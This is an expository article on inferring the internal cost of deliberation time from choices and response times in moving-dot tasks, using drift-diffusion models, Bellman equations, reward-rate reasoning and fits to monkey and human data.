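# Inferring the cost of time from choices and decision times by reversing dynamic programming

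## Deciding when to stop, and the problem of reading costs from behaviour

A decision maker who can gather information before choosing must decide when to stop as well as which option to take. More information makes a correct choice likelier, but gathering it takes effort and uses time that could have earned something elsewhere. Dynamic programming, a method for sequences of decisions that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best stopping rule given the value of a correct choice and the cost of each further moment. The calculation can also run in reverse. An observer who knows when a person or animal stopped, and assumes it stopped at the best moment, can infer the cost that would make that moment best. Neuroscientists have used this reasoning to study judgements of moving dots, and economists have used it to study the replacement of worn bus engines. How reliable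 the inferred cost is depends on what the observer had to assume about the rest of the decision maker's situation.

The moving-dots task is the standard laboratory case. On each trial some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the others jump to random places, and the viewer reports the direction when ready. The difficulty depends on coherence, the probability that a given dot moves with the group. The direction is clear almost at once when coherence is high, but when it is low the viewer has to watch for a while, because any brief stretch of the display may happen to favour the wrong side. A correct answer earns a reward such as juice or money, and after a pause a new trial begins. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, treat the task as typical of problems in which the evidence is obviously relevant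 but its reliability is unknown.

### Evidence that adds up

Drugowitsch (2015), in *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, divides time into short steps of length δt and treats the evidence the viewer gets from the display in each step as a random number with mean μ·δt and variance δt. The sign of μ gives the direction of motion (positive for right), and its size gives the strength of the evidence. The viewer keeps a running total, X, of these numbers. The part of X that comes from real motion grows in proportion to time, whereas the noise typically grows only with the square root of time, so the viewer can tell left from right after a long look even when a short one is not enough. A drift-diffusion model consists of this running total, which drifts at the average rate μ and jitters because of the noise, and two limits, one for each answer.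 The viewer chooses an answer when the total reaches the limit for that answer.

Let g, the belief, be the probability that "right" is correct, given the evidence so far. It starts at ½ if both directions are equally common. If every trial has the same strength |μ|, and the viewer knows it, Bayes' rule turns the total into a belief:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|μ|X))

With |μ| = 1, totals of 1 and 2 give beliefs of 0.88 and 0.98, while totals of −1 and −2 give 0.12 and 0.02. The path X took to reach its total doesn't affect the belief and, in this case, neither does the time it took.

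Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and an error 0. Someone who answers at once picks the more likely direction and can expect the larger of g and 1 − g, which is the stop payoff. Watching longer cannot lower that expectation, since the viewer can ignore new evidence, and it raises the expectation whenever new evidence might reverse the choice. For example, suppose the viewer's belief is 0.6 and another second would move it to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability. Answering now earns 0.6 on average. Answering a second later earns 0.8 on average in the first case and 0.6 in the second, because the viewer would switch to "left", so the overall average is 0.7. With noisy dots there is always some chance of a reversal, so a viewer for whom time had no cost would never stop watching. Drugowitsch reaches the same conclusion for a viewer who cares only about accuracy, and adds that people and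 animals clearly do not behave like that. Time must therefore have some cost for them.

### The best moment to stop on a single trial

Let c(t) be the cost of time, meaning the viewer's internal cost per second of gathering evidence, t seconds into the decision. It may represent the effort of paying attention, and it may change during the trial. The total cost of time for a decision made at time T is C(T), the area under c(t) from 0 to T.

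At every moment the viewer has three options. Choosing right pays g on average, and choosing left pays 1 − g. Waiting for one more step costs c(t)·δt and leaves the viewer with a new belief, g′, and the same three options. Write V(g, t) for the value of the viewer's position, meaning the reward that the viewer can expect from time t onwards, less the costs still to come, if every later decision is the best one available. This value is the largest of three quantities:

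V(g, t) = max{ g,  1 − g,  E[V(g′, t + δt)] − c(t)·δt }

This is the Bellman equation for a single trial, where E is the average over the beliefs that the next step may produce. The V on the right belongs to a later moment than the V on the left, so the equation can be solved by backward induction. This method solves the last moment first, when there is nothing left to wait for, then uses those values to solve the moment before it, and so on back to the start.

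A small example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Instead of a stream of evidence, the viewer gets separate glances, each of which costs 0.05 and points to the true direction with probability 0.7. After the last glance the viewer must answer, so the value there is the stop payoff. The calculation then moves back to the point where one glance remains. A viewer whose belief lies between 0.3 and 0.7 will follow that glance, since it outweighs the evidence so far, and will be right with probability 0.7. After subtracting the cost of the glance, waiting is worth 0.65. Answering at once is better only if the belief is above 0.65 or below 0.35.

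Suppose a viewer has two glances remaining and a belief of 0.70. Answering now gives an expected reward of 0.70. Another glance agrees with the viewer's leaning with probability 0.58 and raises the belief to 0.845, where it is best to answer. It disagrees with probability 0.42 and returns the belief to 0.5, which has a value of 0.65 by the earlier calculation. The average is 0.763, or 0.713 after subtracting 0.05 for the glance, so the viewer should look again. Answering is better only when the belief is above about 0.72.

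The stopping bound is the belief at which answering and waiting are worth the same. In the example, the bound for answering "right" is about 0.72 with two glances remaining and 0.65 with one. The corresponding bounds for answering "left" are 0.28 and 0.35. The viewer waits while the belief is between the bounds and answers when it reaches either one. A higher charge per glance moves the bounds closer to ½. At a charge of 0.10, the upper bound with one glance remaining would be 0.60.

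For the dots, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran the same procedure on a computer, with 500 levels of belief and time steps of 5 milliseconds. Backward induction has to start from a last moment, but their task has none because the viewer may watch indefinitely. They therefore assumed that the viewer will certainly have answered by five times the period of interest (10 seconds if all decisions fall within 2). The distance matters because an approaching deadline by itself lowers the bound, which is the only reason the bound dropped from 0.72 to 0.65 in the example with glances. Moving the deadline even later did not significantly change their values.

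### Many trials in a row

In most experiments one trial follows another, and a slow answer delays every reward still to come. A viewer in this position does best to maximise the reward rate, which Drugowitsch and colleagues define as

ρ = (E[R] − E[C(T)]) / (E[T] + E[tᵢ] + E[tₚ])

R is the reward for the choice, and T is the decision time, the part of the viewer's delay spent gathering evidence. The inter-trial interval tᵢ runs from one choice to the start of the next trial, and tₚ is any extra delay the experimenter imposes after an error. The averages are over a long series of trials. Because the numerator subtracts the viewer's internal costs, ρ differs from the juice or money earned per minute, and an experimenter cannot measure it directly.

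The single-trial equation does not work for an endless series of trials, because every position would have an infinite value. To fix this, Drugowitsch and colleagues borrowed a method from a branch of machine learning concerned with long-run averages. They subtract ρ, the average net reward per second, for every second that passes, whether the viewer is watching the dots or waiting for the next trial. If a viewer nets 0.8 per trial and each trial lasts four seconds, including the gap, then ρ is 0.2 per second. Watching for one more second gives up 0.2 of future reward on top of the internal cost, so the total cost of that second is κ(t) = c(t) + ρ. The viewer would therefore have a reason to stop even if watching the dots were effortless and c(t) were zero.

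With this charge in place, the Bellman equation for repeated trials is

V(g, t) = max{ g − ρ[tᵢ + (1 − g)tₚ],  1 − g − ρ[tᵢ + g·tₚ],  E[V(g′, t + δt)] − [c(t) + ρ]·δt }

The terms for choosing right and choosing left now include a charge for the delay before the next trial. This delay is longer on average for a less confident viewer, because errors add penalty time. Strictly, both terms should also include the value of starting the next trial, V(½, 0), but Drugowitsch and colleagues set it to zero. They can do this because the viewer's choices depend only on differences between values, so adding the same amount to every value in the series leaves the choices unchanged. Setting it to zero also means that the reward from an average trial equals the charge for its time. In the example, a trial brings in 0.8, and the charge for its four seconds is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

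The same requirement, that the value at the start of a trial be zero, determines the reward rate ρ, which nobody knows in advance. It is called the self-consistency condition below. The analyst guesses ρ, runs the backward induction and checks the start value. If it is positive, trials bring in more than the charge for their time and the guess was too low; if it is negative, the guess was too high. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) applied the method to choices between goods in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*. They report that the start value always falls as ρ rises, provided there is some delay between choices. So only one reward rate can bring it to zero.

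All this assumes a session of fixed length, in which quick answers leave time for more trials. If the session instead has a fixed number of trials, hurrying gains nothing, and Tajima and colleagues point out that the viewer should then treat each choice as if it stood alone. A very long inter-trial interval has almost the same effect, because a second saved on the decision is a negligible part of the total time per trial.

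### Why the bound is level in some tasks and falls in others

When every trial is equally hard, the viewer knows how hard, and the cost per second is constant, the best bound stays at the same belief throughout the trial. A viewer who holds a belief of 0.8 after three seconds faces the same decision as one who holds it after one second, because the next second of dots will be just as informative and have the same cost, and a correct answer will earn the same reward. Belief here depends only on the total X, so a constant bound on belief is also a constant bound on X, and a drift-diffusion model with two fixed limits is the best possible procedure.

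Experimenters usually mix easy and hard trials without announcing which is which, so elapsed time is evidence of difficulty. On an easy trial, the total would probably have grown large early on. A viewer who is still undecided after three seconds can therefore infer that the trial is probably hard and that the next second will probably add little. Waiting is now worth less than it was at the same belief earlier in the trial, and the viewer should settle for less confidence. The bound falls towards ½ even though the cost of time has not changed. In the calculations of Drugowitsch and colleagues, it falls faster still if the cost rises during the trial, if the trials are harder on average, or if the inter-trial interval is short.

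The formula for belief shows where time enters. Suppose that μ varies from trial to trial according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Then

g = Φ( X / √(t + 1/v) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes ½ when X is zero. With v = 1, a total of 2 gives a belief of 0.92 after one second, 0.84 after three and 0.75 after eight, because evidence that took eight seconds to collect probably came from a weak and therefore less trustworthy signal. Belief also becomes harder to shift. From the formula that Drugowitsch gives for changes in belief it follows that, again with v = 1, the viewer needs about 50 milliseconds of dots after four seconds to move the belief as much as 10 milliseconds would have moved it at the outset.

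This result makes it harder to infer costs from behaviour, because a falling bound may come from the mixture of difficulties, from a cost that rises during the trial, or from both. An observer who wrongly assumed that difficulty was fixed would attribute the whole fall to a rising cost. The same observer could also miss a falling cost, since a level bound on belief in a task of mixed difficulty would imply a cost that falls during the trial. Nothing here establishes that real decision makers relax their criterion as they should. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested whether they do by manipulating the cost of time.

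### From the bound back to the cost

The forward problem is to find the bound from the payoffs, the timing of the trials, the mix of difficulties and the cost of time. In the inverse problem, the observer gets the bound from behaviour and knows everything else except the cost. Answering and waiting are worth the same at the bound, so the observer can solve that equality for the cost. In the example with glances, if the viewer with one glance left answers at beliefs above 0.65 and looks again at beliefs below it, the observer only has to subtract 0.65 from 0.70 to recover the cost of 0.05. With a continuous stream of evidence, the observer has to find the later costs before the earlier ones, because the value of waiting depends on the later costs, and has to find ρ as well.

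The subtraction gives 0.05 only because the observer took a correct answer to be worth 1 and an error to be worth 0. Suppose instead that an error is worth −1 to the viewer, perhaps because it is embarrassing. Following the last glance then brings 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and answering at a belief of 0.65 brings 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so the cost per glance that makes the two equally good is 0.10. A viewer with a cost of 0.10 per glance who values errors at −1 therefore behaves exactly like one with a cost of 0.05 who values them at 0. A cost is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Here the choices determine only the ratio of the cost to the difference in value between a correct answer and an error, so the observer has to get that difference from somewhere else.

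Deciding when to stop and inferring costs from behaviour were both studied before they were applied to judgements about moving dots. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, developed sequential analysis for industrial quality control. Instead of fixing the sample size beforehand, an inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence passes either of two limits. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, reversed dynamic programming by asking which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem for control engineering of finding every measure of performance for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a rule that sets a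 machine's input from its present state. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied the idea to published models of human operators, assuming that the operators were trying to optimise something. Their results were inconclusive, and they warned that the problem is trivial unless the loss function is restricted, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to sequential decisions in general, where the task is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

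## One known difficulty: the cost of time calculated from accuracy

If all trials share one known difficulty, the best decision bound is constant over time, and an observer can calculate the total cost of time, κ, from how often the viewer is right, using only algebra. To separate the internal cost c from κ, the observer also needs to know the rewards and the time between trials. Small errors in either can make the estimate of c negative when the true cost is positive.

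### Accuracy and decision time at a given bound

Let μ be the size of the drift, let the noise have a variance of 1 per second, and suppose that the viewer answers when the running total X reaches θ or −θ. The belief in the chosen answer at that moment is 1/(1 + exp(−2μθ)). A viewer who always stops at this belief, and whose beliefs are accurate, is right equally often, so the belief is also the accuracy p. Writing L for the logarithm of the odds of being right,

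L = ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2μθ

The mean decision time follows from a short argument. The total moves towards the correct limit by μ per second on average, and the noise averages out, so the mean total at the moment of decision is μ·E[T]. But the total ends at the correct limit on a fraction p of trials and at the wrong one on the rest, which makes its mean (2p − 1)θ. Therefore

E[T] = (2p − 1)θ / μ = (2p − 1)L / (2μ²)

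For a viewer with μ = 1 who is right on 80% of trials, L is ln 4, or 1.386, the limits are ±0.693, and the mean decision time is 0.416 seconds. An observer who does not know μ can calculate it from the same equation after measuring the accuracy and the mean decision time.

### From accuracy to the total price of time

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error earns nothing. The viewer wants the bound that makes p − κ·E[T] as large as possible. A small increase in L raises accuracy at the rate p(1 − p) and lengthens the mean decision time at the rate [2p − 1 + 2p(1 − p)L] / (2μ²). At the best bound the extra accuracy is worth exactly what the extra time costs, so κ is the first rate divided by the second. Dividing top and bottom by p(1 − p) leaves

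κ = 2μ² / (e^L − e^(−L) + 2L)

For the viewer who is right 80% of the time, κ = 2 / (4 − 0.25 + 2.773) = 0.307 points per second. The trade-off around the bound gives the same answer. Going from 79% to 80% correct takes another 0.032 seconds on average, which gains 0.316 points per extra second. Going from 80% to 81% takes another 0.034 seconds, which gains 0.297. A viewer who stops at 80% must therefore value a second at between 0.297 and 0.316 points.

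Maximising over a single height is enough because the best bound is constant over time. Drugowitsch computed the best bounds for this case by direct maximisation and by dynamic programming, and the results matched well.

The formula gives a positive κ for every accuracy between 50% and 100%. With μ = 1, κ is 1.22 for a hasty viewer who is right 60% of the time and 0.08 for a careful one who is right 95% of the time. One accuracy measured in one condition therefore cannot show that the viewer stops optimally. The observer assumes optimal stopping and calculates κ from the accuracy.

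### Splitting the price into internal cost and lost reward

In a long session of repeated trials, κ is the sum of the internal cost c and the reward rate ρ. Let W be the expected reward of a trial minus κ times the mean decision time. The self-consistency condition requires that W just cover the charge for the inter-trial interval tᵢ, so

ρ = W / tᵢ  and  c = κ − W / tᵢ

In the example, W = 0.8 − 0.307 × 0.416 = 0.672. If the interval is 4 seconds, ρ is 0.168 and c is 0.139, a plausible cost for the effort of watching. If the interval is 2 seconds, ρ is 0.336, which is more than the whole price of time (0.307), so c is −0.030 and the viewer would be benefiting from watching the dots. If an error in the 2-second case loses a point instead of earning nothing, c is 0.441. Every row of the following table describes the same behaviour, 80% correct after 0.416 seconds on average.

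| Points for a correct answer | Points for an error | Interval (s) | κ | ρ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.307 | 0.336 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.307 | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.613 | 0.172 | 0.441 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.613 | 0.086 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.613 | 0.672 | −0.059 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.307 | 0.586 | −0.280 |

A negative cost means that the viewer watches for longer than someone who found watching effortless. With a 2-second interval and no penalty for errors, the effortless viewer would do best to answer after 0.375 seconds on average and be right 78.7% of the time. The viewer in the example takes 41 milliseconds longer, which lowers the points earned per second by less than 0.1%. The sign of c therefore depends on a delay that the viewer has almost no incentive to avoid. The delay is also hard to measure, because an accuracy of 80% estimated from 500 trials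 has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, more than the gap between 78.7% and 80%.

Even so, people do seem to deliberate for too long. *When to choose*, a paper on information seeking, proposes that people try to optimise their rate of information gain as well as their rate of material reward. Here, information would be a benefit of watching, making c smaller or negative. A dislike of errors would produce the same delay. In the 2-second case, each 0.1 points of private penalty for an error adds 0.047 to the inferred c, so a penalty of only 0.063 points would bring c up to zero. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy and mean decision time in a single condition whether a viewer enjoys watching or slightly minds being wrong.

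The interval should include non-decision time, the part of the response time spent on sensing and moving rather than gathering evidence, because the viewer cannot shorten it by lowering the bound. Drugowitsch and colleagues added each subject's average non-decision time to the interval. They had no record of how long their human subjects took to fix their eyes on the centre of the screen before a trial, so they assumed 500 milliseconds. In the example, adding half a second to the 2-second interval changes the sign of c, from −0.030 to 0.038.

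An extra delay after errors also matters, because it increases the loss from an error. If the delay is tₚ, the reward rate becomes W / [tᵢ + (1 − W)tₚ], where W is calculated without the delay, and κ rises by a factor of 1 + ρtₚ. In the 2-second case, adding one second after each error gives κ = 0.395, ρ = 0.289 and c = 0.106.

### Rescaling and shifting the rewards

Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies κ, ρ and c by the same constant and leaves behaviour unchanged. If the viewer's correct answers are worth 2 points instead of 1, c in the 2-second case goes from −0.030 to −0.059. The sign of c and its size relative to ρ stay the same.

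Adding a constant b to the reward for both outcomes has a different effect. The viewer receives b whether the answer is right or wrong, so the benefit of better evidence does not change and neither does κ. But every trial is now worth b more, which raises ρ by b/tᵢ and lowers the inferred c by the same amount. In the last row of the table, the viewer receives an extra half point per trial, and c falls from −0.030 to −0.280. A viewer who earned more per trial would have more to gain by hurrying, so if behaviour is the same, watching must be less unpleasant, or more pleasant, than it would otherwise have seemed.

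The case in which an error loses a point combines the two operations. Doubling the rewards of 1 and 0 gives 2 and 0, and subtracting 1 then gives 1 and −1. The doubling takes c to −0.059 and the subtraction adds 0.5, so nearly all of the change in c comes from the lower level of reward rather than from the larger gap between success and failure.

For a single choice, the level of reward b would not matter, because the viewer would collect it once however long the choice took. In repeated trials, however, the observer can obtain any value of c by choosing b. The viewer's freedom to leave restricts this range. If leaving is worth nothing and the viewer stays, ρ cannot be negative, so c can be at most κ.

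In practice observers often have to guess the level. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* describes subjects who received no explicit reward for correct answers, and assumes an internal reward of one for each. Drugowitsch and colleagues paid their human subjects the same however well they performed, so their analysis included several possible penalties for errors. The paper's conclusions were qualitatively the same under each penalty, but the arithmetic above suggests that such choices affect the overall level of a cost much more than they affect a qualitative conclusion.

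Some evidence suggests that people respond to reward and punishment separately, as the algebra predicts. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* reports an experiment in which larger rewards lowered the bound and larger penalties raised it. A larger penalty makes errors worse and each trial worth less, and both effects favour taking more time. A larger reward also widens the gap between success and failure, but it makes the next trial more attractive, which favours speed. In the experiment, larger rewards also increased the drift, so an observer would have to estimate μ again at each reward level before calculating the cost of time.

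### The published formulas for the best bound

Psychologists reached the same equation by asking which bound a person with known costs should use. Edwards (1965), in *Optimal strategies for seeking information*, derived the best bound for someone who pays for each unit of viewing time and loses a fixed amount for each error. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, restate his result with a single parameter q, the weight on errors divided by the weight on time. Setting q = 1/κ and the noise to 1 in their equation gives the formula for κ above. The equation has no closed-form solution for the bound, so finding the bound from the costs requires numerical methods, but an observer who knows the bound can find κ by rearranging the equation.

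Edwards also found a relation between accuracy and decision time that does not involve the drift. In the present notation, it gives the average cost of time per trial, κ·E[T], from accuracy alone. At 80% correct, this cost is 0.128 points. Its maximum is about 0.136 points, at an error rate of about 13.5%. For an optimal viewer, the average cost of decision time is therefore at most about a seventh of the difference in points between a correct answer and an error, whatever the difficulty of the task.

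For repeated trials, Bogacz and colleagues define the reward rate as correct answers per unit of time, with no internal cost of watching, which is equivalent to setting c = 0. They consider it an advantage that this criterion has no free parameters, since the best decision time, as a fraction of the interval, then depends only on the error rate. At 20% errors the fraction is 0.190, so a mean decision time of 0.416 seconds is optimal for a viewer with no cost of watching only if the interval is 2.19 seconds. The formula for c gives zero at that interval, negative values for shorter intervals and positive values for longer ones. If an error loses as much as a correct answer earns, c is zero at an interval of 0.56 seconds instead. Without a penalty for errors, the best fraction never exceeds roughly a fifth, so a viewer whose decisions take much more than a fifth of the interval must have a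 negative c at any accuracy.

The symbol c means different things in different papers. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* uses it for both the effort of holding evidence in memory and implicit costs such as lost opportunities, some of which belong to ρ here. Comparing costs between papers therefore requires first checking what each one counted.

### Telling the explanations apart

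An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by changing the interval. Suppose two viewers behave identically when the interval is 2 seconds, but one has a cost of −0.030 and loses nothing for an error, while the other has a cost of 0.441 and loses a point. If the interval rises to 4 seconds and both adjust optimally, the first should be right 89% of the time and take 0.83 seconds on average, while the second should be right 82% of the time and take 0.49 seconds. Two intervals give two equations, which are enough to find both the internal cost and the value of an error in units of the difference between success and failure. A third interval would test whether the same two values still fit.

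This works only if people adjust to the interval as the theory requires. Bogacz and colleagues describe an experiment by Busemeyer and Rapoport in which participants chose bounds close to those that minimised their total losses from time and errors. The evidence that people maximise reward rate is weaker. *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* tested four predictions of that hypothesis in two experiments, and the data supported only some of them.

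## Moving-dot judgements: reading belief from choices and response times

When a session mixes easy and hard trials, the best bound changes during the trial, so overall accuracy is not enough to calculate the cost of time. The calculation requires knowing how sure the viewer was at every moment when a decision might end. In 2012, Drugowitsch and colleagues worked this out for two monkeys and six people, using choices and response times from two earlier experiments, and concluded that the cost of time rose as a decision went on. To infer belief from behaviour, they assumed that the viewers understood the task, which a good fit to choices and response times cannot confirm.

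### The monkeys, the people and their schedules

The monkey data came from *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman and Shadlen, 2002), in which rhesus monkeys judged the dots while their brain activity was recorded. There were 2,615 trials from monkey B and 3,534 from monkey N. The human data came from *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy* (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005), with about 562 trials from each of six practised people. In both experiments, the coherence on each trial was chosen at random from 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2%, and the viewer answered by looking at one of two targets. At 0%, the dots contained no information about direction, so accuracy had to be about 50%.

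The monkeys earned a drink for each correct answer, but no sooner than 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared for B and 1,200 for N. When they answered late enough that this minimum did not delay the drink, it still took an average of 149 milliseconds to arrive for B and 116 for N. Answering before 651 milliseconds for B or 1,084 for N therefore did not bring the drink any sooner.

Drugowitsch and colleagues put the average interval from one answer to the next set of dots at 2,311 milliseconds for B and 2,058 for N. These totals are the sum of the delay of the drink, the time the monkey took to look at the fixation point, and the 700 milliseconds between the targets and the dots. They leave out the delay between fixation and the appearance of the targets, which the paper lists as 861 milliseconds for B and 652 for N. Unless the fixation time already includes that delay, the true intervals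 were 3,172 and 2,710 milliseconds. As in the earlier examples, longer intervals would raise the inferred internal cost.

After each answer, a tone indicated whether it was right. The 2012 paper states that this feedback came immediately, that there was no minimum time, and that the next fixation point appeared 1.5 seconds after a correct answer and 2 seconds after an error. In the original report, by Palmer and colleagues, the tone instead sounded after the answer or one second after the dots appeared, whichever was later, and the blank interval began only after the tone. Answering faster within the first second therefore did not bring the next trial any sooner. The parameters that Palmer and colleagues fitted give a mean response time at 0% coherence below one second for five of the six people, so most of those five people's answers probably came within that second.

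Four of the six were also told to aim for a mean response time of about 800 milliseconds on the hardest displays. The other two were authors and had no target. In a second experiment, Palmer and colleagues asked two people to aim for half a second, one second or two seconds, and the fitted limit on accumulated evidence rose from about 0.5 at the fastest target to 1.3 at the slowest. An observer who infers a cost of time from people with a target will therefore include the effect of the target in that cost.

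### Why accuracy reveals belief

An experimenter can't observe a monkey's belief directly but can infer it from how often the monkey chooses correctly. If choices made half a second into a decision are right 80% of the time, a viewer who understands the task should have held a belief of 0.8 when making them.

Counting trials shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 trials with rightward motion and 1,000 with leftward motion. In one short window of time, 40 of the rightward trials reach the upper limit, producing the answer "right", and 10 reach the lower limit. If the process treats the two directions alike, 10 of the leftward trials reach the upper limit in that window and 40 reach the lower. Of the 50 trials that reach the upper limit in the window, 40 are rightward, so a viewer in one of them should believe in "right" with probability 0.8. An experimenter who looks only at the rightward trials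 also finds 50 decisions in the window, 40 of them correct.

Write P(+ | right) for the probability of reaching the upper limit at time t when the motion is rightward, P(− | right) for the lower limit, and similarly for leftward motion. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the belief at the upper limit as

g = P(+ | right) / [P(+ | right) + P(+ | left)]

Mirror symmetry means that P(+ | left) = P(− | right). Substituting,

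g = P(+ | right) / [P(+ | right) + P(− | right)]

The right-hand side is the fraction of decisions at time t that are correct when the motion is rightward. The proof uses two symmetry conditions. Each motion strength must be equally common in both directions, and a rightward trial must be as likely to reach the upper limit at any given time as a leftward trial is to reach the lower one.

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, examined what happens when these conditions fail. If the example had 2,000 rightward trials and still 1,000 leftward ones, with the same limits, the upper limit would collect 80 rightward trials and 10 leftward ones. The belief in "right" there should be 0.89, although accuracy on rightward trials is still 80%. At the lower limit, the belief in "left" should be only 0.67. Sorting the trials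 by the answer given and the time it took, instead of by the true direction, solves the problem. Of the 90 "right" answers in the window, 80 are correct, which matches the belief.

The equality also requires a single running total. In a race model, each answer has its own total, and the first to reach its limit determines the choice. The viewer should be less sure when the losing total was also near its limit, but the experimenter cannot observe that total and so can infer only the average belief from accuracy. In simulations by Drugowitsch and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy in a time window and belief on single trials was close to 1 for the drift-diffusion model and about 0.18 for a race between two totals.

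### From accumulated evidence and elapsed time to belief

The earlier formula for turning the running total X and the elapsed time t into a belief assumes normally distributed strengths, which does not quite suit an experiment with six fixed coherences. If a fraction pₘ of trials have strength μₘ, the belief in "right" is

g(X, t) = Σ wₘ·exp(μₘX) / Σ wₘ·[exp(μₘX) + exp(−μₘX)],  where wₘ = pₘ·exp(−μₘ²t/2)

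The sums run over the six strengths. The weight wₘ shrinks fastest for strong motion, so elapsed time is again evidence of a hard trial. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that this version fitted the data better than the one with the normal distribution.

The formula still holds when the viewer stops at a bound. A viewer who is still watching after a second knows that the total has not touched either limit, but this adds nothing to what the current total shows about the direction. In the earlier example, each separate glance points the correct way with probability 0.7. If three glances have favoured "right" and one "left", they could have come in four orders, each (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, times as probable if the answer is "right" as if it is "left". If the viewer stops as soon as one side leads by two, the two orders that begin with two glances for "right" can no longer occur. But the odds for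 each remaining order are still 5.4, so the belief is still 0.845.

The same holds for the dots. The probability of any path is the product of a first factor that depends on the details of the path but not on μ, and a second factor, exp(μX − μ²t/2), that depends on the path only through its endpoint X and duration t. A bound removes some paths and so changes the sum of the first factors, but that sum is the same for every μ and cancels in Bayes' rule. The observer can therefore convert any limit θ(t) on the total into a bound on belief by substituting X = θ(t) into the formula.

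### Why accuracy at one difficulty is the wrong measure

The viewer does not know the coherence of the current trial, so the viewer's belief is an average over all the coherences the trial might have. The experimenter knows the coherence and can sort trials by it, but the accuracy at a single coherence differs from the viewer's belief. For decisions made at time t, that accuracy follows from the formula for one known difficulty, with θ(t) as the limit.

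The table compares the two for an invented viewer with a constant limit of 0.71 on the total and a drift of 21 times the coherence. These are the average parameters that Palmer and colleagues fitted to their six people. All six coherences are equally common. The two right-hand columns show which trials produce the decisions at 0.2 seconds and at 1 second.

| Coherence | Accuracy at this coherence | Share of decisions at 0.2 s | Share of decisions at 1 s |
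|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 16% | 39% |
| 3.2% | 72% | 17% | 34% |
| 6.4% | 87% | 20% | 23% |
| 12.8% | 98% | 27% | 4% |
| 25.6% | over 99% | 20% | under 1% |
| 51.2% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Weighting the accuracies by these shares gives an average of 84% at 0.2 seconds and 68% at 1 second, so a well-informed viewer's belief on stopping should equal the average for that time. Accuracy at each coherence is the same at both times, but the average falls because the late decisions come mostly from hard trials.

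An experimenter who compared belief with accuracy separately at each coherence would think this viewer badly calibrated. After one second, the viewer's belief is 0.68 both on trials where accuracy is 50% and on trials where it is 98%. Psychologists have often reported that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Drugowitsch and colleagues showed in 2014 that a perfectly rational viewer would appear to show this effect whenever the experimenter sorts trials by a difficulty that the viewer cannot see.

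Accuracy at a single coherence is still useful for checking the shape of the bound. With a constant bound, accuracy would not depend on decision time, as in the table. The monkeys' accuracy rose briefly and then fell as decisions took longer, closely matching what Drugowitsch and colleagues predicted from one falling bound for all coherences.

### Fitting the bound

Plotting pooled accuracy against response time is not enough to obtain the belief curve. Response time includes non-decision time, which varies, so two trials with the same response time may have had different decision times. Some answers may also be lapses, meaning random answers unrelated to the dots. Finally, the human data contain few trials. If 562 trials are spread evenly over 20 time windows, each window has about 28 trials, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points.

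Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore fitted a model of the whole process. They built the limit θ(t) by adding ten overlapping bumps, each a piece of a cosine wave centred on a different moment, and fitted the height of each bump to the data. The limits could stay level, fall, or rise before falling. The upper and lower limits were mirror images, and the same pair applied to every coherence. Drift was proportional to coherence. Non-decision time was a fixed minimum plus a random extra amount. For the monkeys, any trial could also be a lapse, in which both answers were equally likely, as were all response times in the observed range. The human data could be fitted without lapses. The model had 15 adjustable parameters for each monkey and 14 for each person, compared with 3 in the constant-bound model of Palmer and colleagues.

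For any setting of these numbers, a computer can calculate the probability of each answer at each millisecond, and from that the probability of all the observed trials. Many settings fit almost equally well, so the researchers sampled from the posterior distribution, in which a setting appears in proportion to its probability given the data. They drew 200,000 settings for each monkey and 400,000 for each person, discarded the first 20,000, and picked 500 of the rest at random. Each of the 500 contains a limit θ(t), which the formula for g turns into a curve of belief against decision time. The spread among the curves measures the uncertainty due to limited data.

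The cost estimates are calculated from these curves and not from accuracy in time windows, which the model reproduced without being fitted to it. For every subject, the model also explained over 90% of the variance across coherences, averaged over accuracy and mean response time. The researchers then compared predicted and observed distributions of response times in 12 conditions, for correct answers and errors at each coherence. No subject differed significantly from the model in more than three conditions. That test has little power where errors are rare (monkey N made only three at 25.6% coherence).

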